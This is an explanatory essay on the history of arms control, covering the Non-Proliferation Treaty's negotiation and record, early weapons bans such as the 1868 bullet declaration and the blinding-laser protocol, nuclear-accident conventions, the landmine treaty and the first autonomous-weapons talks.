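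The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, was signed on 5 August 1963. The lag from Castle Bravo was nine years and five months, almost as long as the lag from Ypres to the Geneva Protocol. Concern about fallout contributed less to a treaty against the spread of weapons, and at first it distracted delegates from one. They were so preoccupied with tests and their health effects that Aiken tried to attach his proposal to an American-backed resolution on suspending tests.

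In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it came close to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. In June 1963, less than eight months after the crisis, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The test ban followed seven weeks later. Its negotiators had been at work since 1958 but had been deadlocked over how many inspections each side would allow. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

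Fischer dates the superpowers' search for common ground on nuclear arms control to the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis. *Memorandum for the Secretary of State* (Bundy, 1962) fits this timing, since it records that on 28 November 1962 Kennedy authorised talks with the Soviet government on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But the proposal he approved refers to conversations that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had already been having with Soviet diplomats, and the Irish resolution had passed a year earlier. Both leaders already had the idea of a treaty, and the crisis probably made them more willing to negotiate one.

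Meanwhile, France became the fourth nuclear state when it tested a bomb in February 1960. In February 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, predicted that eight more countries could have the bomb within ten years. The next month Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states, which he called "the greatest possible danger and hazard".

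In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) separated this fear from the others, saying he was not even talking about the contamination that all those countries' tests would cause. He mentioned Hiroshima only to give a sense of scale, saying that after 10 or 15 tests, a newcomer might have a bomb two or three times as powerful as the one dropped there. Aiken had used Hiroshima in much the same way. Both men worried that more nuclear states would make war more likely, and they knew from the destruction of 1945 how bad even a primitive bomb would be.

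China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. President Lyndon Johnson then set up the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary (*Johnson Gets Report on Nuclear Policies*, press report, 1965). The committee warned that the world was close to "a point of no return". If India or Japan responded to China by building its own bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt might follow, and then Germany. The committee thought the spread of weapons could start to accelerate within months and urged Johnson to seek a treaty without waiting for NATO to settle its nuclear plans.

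China's nuclear test explains the urgency of 1965 better than Hiroshima does, since Hiroshima was almost twenty years in the past. But the test was not a sufficient cause either. The American disarmament agency had been arguing for a treaty before the test, and the main obstacle to one remained two months afterward.

### West Germany and the shared fleet

That obstacle was an American plan for a Multilateral Force. By 1963 it had become a proposal for a fleet of surface ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. Its supporters thought it would prevent proliferation by giving West Germany a voice in nuclear strategy and so removing its reason to build a bomb.

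Soviet officials thought it would have the opposite effect. In April 1963 their ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that West Germany would first get the force to decide by majority vote, which would remove the American veto over firing the missiles. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Alberque was an arms control official at NATO, writing in a personal capacity.

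In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his allies that he would not oppose NATO's sharing arrangements if a treaty kept nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Poland's leader, Wladyslaw Gomulka, objected strongly. A year later, two days before the Chinese test, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. The Warsaw Pact countries pressed his successors to take a harder line, and in December 1964 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Rusk that Moscow would regard the shared fleet as a "hostile act".

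Soviet protests were only one reason the plan for the fleet failed. France disliked the increase in American leadership that it implied. Britain was uneasy about West German access to the weapons and proposed a different force, which Johnson thought unworkable. The West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, alarmed other allies by saying that his country and the United States might share weapons on their own if NATO could not agree. In December 1964 Johnson ordered officials to stop pressing the allies, then leaked his own classified order so that Moscow would know. Some of his officials kept lobbying for the fleet.

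In 1965, McNamara proposed that West Germany and other allies join a committee to plan how NATO might use nuclear weapons, instead of owning any themselves. Officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of a fleet.

### From rival drafts to identical ones

On 17 August 1965 the United States submitted a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which it co-chaired with the Soviet Union. The draft barred nuclear states from transferring weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state. This wording left room for a jointly crewed, nuclear-armed fleet, because no single country would control it.

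The Soviet draft followed on 24 September. It denied non-nuclear states any right to "participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. That ruled out the fleet and, read strictly, also ruled out existing NATO arrangements, such as training allied crews to deliver American warheads. Spurgeon Keeny, on the White House staff, read it that way but thought the Soviet Union might drop the language that threatened those arrangements if the United States gave up the fleet.

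Eight non-aligned members of the committee set out their own demands in a resolution, which the General Assembly adopted in November 1965 by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. It called for a treaty that would have no loopholes, balance the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states, and be a step towards disarmament.

The superpowers took nearly a year to make the trade that Keeny had foreseen. In September 1966 Rusk and Gromyko set up a joint working group in New York, which drafted Articles I and II within about a week. Gromyko accepted that the treaty would list only what it prohibited and would cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carried them. The Soviet side dropped the word "participate" and its proposed bans on training allies and stationing weapons on allies' territory. The Americans accepted a ban on transfers to groups of states as well as to individual states,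 which ended the Multilateral Force. That same week Erhard told Johnson that nobody still expected a hardware solution. Johnson reportedly gave the text "not one chance in a hundred" of Soviet approval, but by December both governments had agreed on everything except inspections.

The United States and the Soviet Union still had to agree on what the treaty's words meant. In April 1967 the Americans gave the Soviet delegation their written answers to questions from NATO allies. The answers stated that the treaty allowed nuclear planning within the alliance and American weapons on allied soil. The Soviet delegation did not comment, and the United States treated silence as consent. This was enough to get a treaty, but the Soviets had not accepted the American reading in writing. In 2015 Russia accused NATO of breaking Articles I and II by training allied servicemen to use nuclear weapons. Alberque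 rejects the charge because the negotiating record shows that both sides drafted the articles to accommodate those arrangements.

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in Geneva, with Article III, on inspections, left blank. In its *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the US Department of State immediately asked its embassies to seek support for the text.

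### Inspectors for EURATOM

The disagreement over Article III was about who should inspect the EURATOM countries, which had their own inspectors. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens. The Soviet Union did not trust a system in which NATO members inspected one another, and it insisted on IAEA inspection in every EURATOM country except France, which had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also refused inspection of its own civilian plants.

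*Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006), by George Bunn, a member of the American delegation, describes how the negotiators got round this. An official in Washington had suggested treating EURATOM's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside auditors, who would check the bookkeepers' work from time to time. West Germany and Italy were not persuaded. Then a Soviet delegate, Roland Timerbaev, proposed letting states accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". This wording allowed EURATOM's members to negotiate with the IAEA as a group, without the treaty naming EURATOM.

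Bunn and Timerbaev had got to know each other on walks in the mountains near Geneva. With one colleague each, they wrote a draft without authorization. The American and Soviet diplomats each told their own government that the other side had written it, though the head of the American delegation privately told Rusk the truth. After further changes the text became Article III, and the two governments presented a complete treaty on 18 January 1968.

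The story comes from Bunn, who was one of the participants, though he also drew on declassified cables. If it is right, part of the delay came from instructions that officials in the two capitals could not change without a quarrel, and four diplomats shortened the delay by ignoring those instructions.

### What the treaty requires

Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help a non-nuclear state to make them. Under Article II, non-nuclear states promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

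Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, which the agency's Statute had not required. It does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states.

Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and calls on countries with the technology to help others. West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, insisted on full access to civilian technology. He and other West Europeans understood the right to include enriching uranium and separating plutonium, processes that can also produce material for bombs. Before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then leave. Article X allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered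 its supreme interests.

In Article VI, all members promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The drafts of August 1967 had no such article. The superpowers added it under pressure from other states, but it sets no deadline or target and provides for no inspections.

The lecture text Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) argues that the treaty's purpose changed during the negotiations, leaving it with conflicting terms. Its first supporters wanted to stop new nuclear states from triggering wars. By 1968 the treaty was also a bargain in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. These concessions made the treaty easier to join but less effective at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

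### Who was bound

Ireland was the first country to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on 1 July 1968, according to *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs. More than 50 others signed that day, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970 with just over 40 ratifications.

Many of the countries that had caused the most worry were missing from the treaty. American records in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describe their objections. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, wanted to keep the option of a bomb because of China and Pakistan. Pakistan would not join without India. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, and Argentina and Chile would not join without Brazil. Australia's prime minister did not want to give up the option of nuclear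 weapons for 25 years, the treaty's original term. Israel also stayed out. France and China did not join until 1992, although the treaty would have let them keep their bombs.

Italy and West Germany waited until 1969 to sign. (Bunn recalls that every EURATOM country except France signed on the first day, but the American records show that these two did not.) The five non-nuclear EURATOM states ratified only in 1975, after negotiating safeguards they could accept. Japan was also slow to join, even though it is the only country to have suffered nuclear attacks. It signed in 1970 and ratified in June 1976, almost 31 years after Hiroshima.

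The treaty also did not prevent the largest arsenals from growing. The figures below are widely used estimates of the world total.

| Year | Nuclear warheads | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 at the end of the year | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1957 | About 6,000 | IAEA Statute in force |
| 1968 | About 39,000 | Non-Proliferation Treaty signed |
| 1986 | About 70,000 | Peak |

The total has since fallen by more than 80%, mostly after the Cold War ended. If the lag for nuclear weapons ends when every country that has them must give them up, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for chemical weapons, it has not ended.

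The treaty's record on the spread of weapons is better. In the mid-1960s American intelligence thought as many as 15 more countries had reasons to want the bomb. Five have built one: Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later gave its weapons up. The Norwegian analysts Maerli and Lodgaard believe the number would have been much higher without the treaty. The political scientist Etel Solingen credits the treaty with some successes but thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival may have mattered more. American security guarantees could also explain some of the restraint, particularly in West Germany and Japan.

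### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council found that it had been running a large secret programme to make bomb material. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. Under the standard safeguards agreement, these visiting inspectors had in practice checked only the material and buildings that Iraq declared.

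The IAEA's governing board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997, about six years after the programme was discovered. A state that accepts the protocol must tell the agency about much more of its nuclear work, including uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and sample surfaces, soil or water to check for traces of undeclared work.

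Six years is short compared with the 23 between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments already had an agency, trained inspectors and a legal duty not to make bombs, and needed only to close a gap in the inspections. They also had a second violation to respond to, because the IAEA found during those years that North Korea was breaching its safeguards agreement. Fischer observes that, over the agency's history, countries with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the IAEA at a distance when all was well and accept a larger role for it when something went wrong.

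The protocol binds only states that individually agree to it, so those with something to hide can decline. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

### The treaty in 2026

In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

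Members review the treaty about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one, the third failure in a row (Kimball, 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*). The modest draft would mainly have reaffirmed earlier commitments.

The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes a contested paragraph that cited Iran's violations of its treaty obligations and stated that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the deadlock to the United States insisting on mentioning Iran's programme, and also criticises the five nuclear-armed members for intransigence. The conference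 president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not force a public confrontation over the paragraph. He asked states to at least agree to strengthen the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The failure did not change any member's legal duties, because the treaty remains in force even when a review conference does not agree on a document.

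## Rules that came before a disaster, or within months of one

With both gas and the atomic bomb, the disaster came first, so those two cases can't show whether governments need a disaster before they accept binding rules. In other cases, governments agreed on rules before armies had used a weapon, or before they had used it widely. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, governments adopted two binding treaties within five months.

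### Explosive bullets, 1868

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that also exploded on soft targets, according to the Red Cross's introduction to the treaty, reproduced in lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*. The new bullet would burst inside a soldier's body and kill him in agony, although an ordinary bullet was usually enough to put him out of the fight.

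Russia offered to give up the bullets if other countries did the same, and invited them to St Petersburg in 1868. It may have been motivated both by its roughly 256,000 casualties in the Crimean War a decade earlier and by a wish to stop rival armies from adopting the weapon. The delegates set out to fix the point at which "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity", in the words of the ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*.

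The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 bans explosive projectiles under 400 grammes, so it covers rifle bullets but not artillery shells. As Trobec (2026) notes, it binds its parties only in wars among themselves. Britain had insisted on that limit, which left it free to use the bullets in colonial wars. Nineteen states joined, most of them European.

The 1868 ban later affected a weapon that its drafters had not foreseen. In the 1890s Britain began making bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded inside the body instead of exploding. The British army's new rifle made small wounds that often failed to stop an attacker, and the "dum-dum" bullet made larger ones. In 1898 members of the British parliament asked whether the bullet broke the 1868 declaration. The government replied that the bullet did not explode, but had more trouble denying that it violated the declaration's spirit. The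 Hague peace conference banned expanding bullets in 1899. Other powers supported the new ban partly because they expected it to hurt only Britain, which accepted it in 1907.

### Bombs from balloons, 1899

The same conference banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Bombs could not be dropped accurately from balloons, and delegates expected better, steerable balloons soon. Several major powers ratified the ban, and it expired on schedule.

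When the second Hague conference discussed renewing the ban in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewal. Britain had refused to ratify the original ban, but it now supported an extension because it feared that aircraft would undermine the protection its navy gave it. A government may therefore support banning a weapon because it expects the weapon to be powerful, if it thinks its rivals would gain more from it.

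The renewal failed to win general acceptance. The conference did extend an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attacks "by whatever means", including those from the air. An Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in November 1911, during a war with Turkey in what is now Libya. By the end of the First World War, all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

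In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules against bombing civilians from the air to terrorise them, but the governments involved never adopted them. At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, the United States proposed abolishing bombers altogether. Some delegations objected that a country could turn its civilian airliners into bombers, and the plan failed. States did not agree on a detailed treaty on bombing from the air until 1977, three decades after air raids destroyed much of urban Germany and Japan.

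### The campaign against blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, but a strong enough beam can also burn the retina. Sweden first proposed banning lasers as blinding weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again with Switzerland at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the campaign, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The few states that wanted the weapons easily got the resolution weakened because the others showed so little interest.

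Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings on blinding laser weapons with laser specialists, eye doctors, psychiatrists and lawyers. The experts gathered evidence that the blindness was untreatable and often led to severe depression. Opponents of a ban had argued that it was better for a soldier to be blinded than killed. The experts disagreed about whether the existing rule against causing unnecessary suffering already made the weapons illegal, but most wanted a treaty specifically on them.

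France then asked for a conference to review the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty designed so that states could add new protocols. France wanted to tighten its rules on landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure left room for anything else. To win support for a ban on blinding lasers, the Red Cross published an eight-page brochure in September 1994, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 ... Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The ban came before any laser disaster, but because lasers had almost no victims to show, its supporters relied on the memory of an earlier disaster to make the danger seem real.

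In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco showed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the main uses. Meanwhile, the US Army was preparing to buy a laser that clipped onto a rifle and could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the campaign, because officials who had thought the weapons were a distant prospect could now see them on sale.

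When government experts met in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose having any protocol. That May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress urged the Pentagon to support a ban. On 31 August the Army approved a contract for 50 prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. In *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), Human Rights Watch suspected that officials had worded the statement to protect the Army's programme, since they described the rifle laser as a weapon against optical equipment. But on 5 October, during the review conference in Vienna, the Pentagon ordered the Army to cancel the programme.

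By then the Army had spent $23 million on the laser. A Pentagon spokesman said it had little real value and needed a backpack so heavy that the soldier could carry nothing else, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. Human Rights Watch had reached a similar conclusion from interviews with people in the laser programmes. Public pressure probably affected when the United States changed its mind, but the military was giving up a weapon that had never worked very well.

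### What the laser protocol bans

The Vienna conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. The conference chairman had set aside only four half-day sessions to negotiate it. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the conference failed to complete its main task of strengthening the rules on landmines.

The protocol bans the use of laser weapons designed at least partly to blind people permanently. It also bans transferring them to anyone. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

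Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. The protocol therefore exempts incidental blinding and requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" against it. The exemption also covers lasers aimed at optical equipment, even though a laser aimed at binoculars passes through them into the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that the exemption cannot make blinding people this way lawful.

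Delegates even struggled to define blindness. An eye specialist told them that the standard scale measures how blurred a person's vision is, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. The delegates kept a figure from the scale anyway, because some governments wanted a clear test for violations and one delegation said its weapons designers needed a number.

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, before blinding lasers had come into wide use. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield. That claim overlooks the 1899 declaration on gas shells, and lasers may already have injured soldiers. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports the Red Cross's own account of an American soldier blinded by a flash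 from an Iraqi bunker in 1991. American military intelligence also thought it highly probable that lasers had caused eye injuries in the Iran–Iraq War.

The ban on blinding lasers seems to have held. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) reviewed the record and found no violation by any member. She attributes this to the nature of the weapon, since governments understood what the lasers did, the ban was narrow, and armies had other ways to achieve the same result, including lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Dazzling lasers remain legal, but not everyone trusted the distinction. As the ban took effect, Human Rights Watch (1998) asked the Pentagon to explain how its dazzling lasers differed from blinding ones.

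Crootof concludes that the laser ban is a poor model for weapons with high military value. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer criticize campaigners on related grounds for copying the strategies used against lasers and landmines.

The ban came before a disaster, but it took 22 years from Sweden's first proposal, almost as long as the time between Hiroshima and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For most of those years, there were no injuries or working weapons to argue about, so governments could ignore the subject.

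### Can an early rule help after it fails?

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described why new technologies are hard to regulate. Early on, a technology is easy to control but its effects are hard to predict. By the time the effects are clear, people have come to depend on it. An essay published by the ICRC (2019) applies this dilemma to autonomous weapons. Renic, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, suggests that the best time to regulate is in between, when a battle-ready weapon seems imminent.

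The lasers fit Renic's suggestion well, because the campaign succeeded soon after the weapons went on sale. The history of air war suggests the opposite. France, Germany and Italy would not renew the balloon ban in 1907 because useful military aircraft seemed close. When a weapon is nearly ready, the danger is easier to believe in, but governments also have a better idea of what they would be giving up.

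Supporters of advance regulation also argue that an early rule can make a later one easier to write, even if the early rule is narrow, cynical or widely ignored. Lawyers and diplomats usually compare a new weapon with one that is already illegal, and reuse principles that governments have accepted before. On this view, it is a mistake to judge an early rule only by what happened in the next war.

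Bullets provide the best evidence that early rules can help later efforts to restrict weapons. The 1868 declaration gave critics of the dum-dum bullet an argument within thirty years, and its principle against unnecessary suffering was central to the case against blinding lasers more than a century later. The evidence from air war is weaker. The League of Nations cited the unadopted rules of 1923 when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China, and a Tokyo court relied on them in 1963 when it judged the atomic bombings. But the rules did not protect the people who lived in those cities, and the treaty of 1977 came 78 years after the balloon ban, by which time the Second World War had given governments other reasons to act. If a treaty that late still counts as evidence that the early rule worked, it is hard to see what could count as evidence against it.

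Three cases are also too few to separate the effect of timing from the effect of the weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rated dozens of attempts at arms control by whether states held back. The table shows their ratings for rules that came before a weapon's wide use or before its deployment in a particular place.

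| Rule | Year | Scharre and Lamberth's rating |
|---|---|---|
| No small explosive projectiles | 1868 | Superseded by technology, but adhered to in spirit |
| No gas shells | 1899 | Failed |
| No bombs from balloons | 1899 | Short lived |
| No weapons in Antarctica | 1959 | Successful |
| No weapons of mass destruction in space | 1967 | Successful |
| No nuclear weapons on the seabed | 1971 | Successful |
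| No biological weapons | 1972 | Generally successful, with some exceptions |
| No weapons with fragments invisible to X-rays | 1980 | Successful |
| No blinding lasers | 1995 | Successful |

Most of these rules succeeded, but they mainly prohibited things that few governments were eager to do, such as building a missile base in Antarctica or using bullets that leave glass in the body. Scharre and Lamberth say that bans on moving weapons into new places worked only when the line was clear and the military value was low. The two rules that failed, on gas shells and balloons, covered weapons that turned out to be useful. The list also leaves out early proposals that never became treaties, so it exaggerates how often early attempts succeed.

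A fairer test would compare early rules with late ones. According to Oxford University, Renic has taken part in a project that does this, using six historical cases of rules made before, during and after a weapon's wide use. Six cases is a small sample, and the weapons all differed from one another.

Scharre and Lamberth think an early ban is more likely to last if it describes what a weapon is meant to do, since nobody can predict the details of a new technology. The laser protocol took that approach. The 1899 ban on gas shells instead specified a method of delivery, so it did not cover gas released from cylinders.

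### Space and germs

Two Cold War treaties came early and had little or no verification. One has held so far, while the Soviet Union broke the other on an enormous scale.

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, a little over nine years after the first satellite launch. It bans placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. It does not cover conventional weapons in orbit, or nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to a target. No country had stationed weapons of mass destruction in space before the treaty, but governments had some idea of the danger because an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific had damaged several satellites in 1962.

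The treaty lets members visit one another's installations on the Moon, but nobody inspects satellites before launch. The treaty has probably survived because neither superpower gave up much. A bomb in orbit is harder to aim and maintain than a missile in a silo, and both countries had plenty of missiles. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it but vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

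The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further by banning possession. Germ weapons had been used before, most seriously by Japan, whose army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. But no country had made them an ordinary weapon of war. The United States, which saw little battlefield use for them, had renounced them in 1969.

The convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By most estimates it came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

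In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

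Even this did not lead to inspections. Members spent more than six years negotiating a verification agreement, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Scharre and Lamberth's rating of "generally successful" is reasonable if it refers to how many countries have complied, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because the main exception was probably the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

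The two treaties were about equally easy to sign, but a laboratory is much easier to hide than a satellite, and the Soviet leadership evidently thought secret germ weapons were worth having.

### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operator errors caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States changed how it trained operators and planned for emergencies. Other countries studied the accident closely but did not negotiate a treaty, because the harm stayed within one country and American regulators could fix the faults themselves.

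In the years after the accident, the IAEA published voluntary guidelines that later negotiators could use. The guidelines covered how countries should report a release of radiation that might cross a border and how they should help one another in an emergency.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout and Sweden demanded an explanation. Radioactive material spread across much of Europe. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year and later resettled some 210,000 more.

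Government experts met at the IAEA in Vienna in July and turned the earlier guidelines into two draft treaties in about four weeks. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification entered into force in October 1986 and the one on assistance in February 1987, ten months after the disaster. That delay is far shorter than any in the history of gas or nuclear weapons.

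The Soviet Union had an unusual incentive to agree. It had just caused the disaster, its silence had angered its neighbours, and Mikhail Gorbachev was promising greater openness. It already belonged to the IAEA, so nobody had to persuade it to join a new organisation during the Cold War.

The conventions also required very little. Under the notification treaty, a country must promptly warn others if an accident could send dangerous radiation across its borders, and must say where and when it happened. It may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Under the assistance treaty, a country can ask for help, and the others must quickly say whether they can give it, but they do not have to give any. Neither treaty regulates how a country builds or runs its reactors, so they would not have prevented the explosion.

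Rules on reactor safety took much longer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety opened for signature in September 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl. Many governments regarded safety as their own business, and the treaty largely leaves it to them. Members must have an independent regulator and submit reports for other members to review, but there are no inspections or penalties. The quick treaties of 1986 therefore don't show that a disaster can produce strict rules quickly.

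The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan produced no new treaty, although it received the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl. Three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami, but the IAEA's members adopted only a voluntary action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to set a stricter standard for reactor design. A conference in 2015 could not agree on the amendment and issued a non-binding declaration instead.

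Part of the explanation is that the rules on warning and assistance already existed by 2011. There was still no enforceable safety standard, and governments were no more willing to accept one than they had been after Chernobyl.

### Landmines, and the countries that left

The Mine Ban Treaty is a famous example of fast diplomacy. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997. They did so that December, 14 months later. The treaty bans use and possession, and requires members to destroy their stocks.

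Those 14 months are counted from an invitation, but if the lag is measured from the first large-scale harm, as it was for gas and the bomb, the ban took about half a century. Armies had laid mines in huge numbers since the Second World War, and by the 1990s mines were killing or injuring roughly 2,000 people a month, many of them civilians in countries no longer at war. A 1980 treaty had regulated their use without much effect, and the conference that banned blinding lasers had failed to improve it.

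The talks went quickly once Canada moved them out of the UN's disarmament bodies, where one country could block a decision. Governments that disliked the text could stay away, and the United States, Russia and China did. The smaller group that remained could agree on a stricter treaty, but the group did not include the countries with the largest armies.

Even so, the treaty had a large effect. Scharre and Lamberth report that states have destroyed or given up more than 53 million mines since signing it. The United States did not join. It pledged in 2014 not to use the mines outside the Korean Peninsula, but later administrations changed that policy more than once.

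Scharre and Lamberth also warned in 2022 that many members might have given up mines only because they didn't expect to need them. Russian forces used at least seven types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine that year, and Russia's neighbours began to reconsider. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, citing the war. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 and the other two in early 2026, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*. Lithuania had already left the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025, the first time any country had withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty.

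The Mine Ban Treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but not during a war. Ukraine, which was already at war, told the other members in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not provide for. More than 150 countries remain members. The five that left all border Russia, which never joined.

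## What governments have agreed on autonomous weapons and advanced AI by December 2026

AI is an unfinished case. Of the issues it raises, diplomats have worked longest on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets on their own once someone has switched them on. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, distinguishes three degrees of human control: a person must approve each attack, can watch the weapon and stop it, or cannot intervene. One drone can sometimes operate in more than one of these modes, so a rule about autonomy has to cover how armies use a weapon as well as how engineers build it.

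### The Geneva talks, 2013 to 2023

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked countries to stop developing, testing and deploying autonomous weapons until they had discussed them internationally. Heyns reported to the Human Rights Council, but governments preferred to discuss weapons in a disarmament forum. That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers, agreed to a French proposal for talks. *Milestones in the Global Legal Framework for Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a timeline of the campaign for a treaty, begins with the gas attack at Ypres. The campaign against blinding lasers had also invoked gas.

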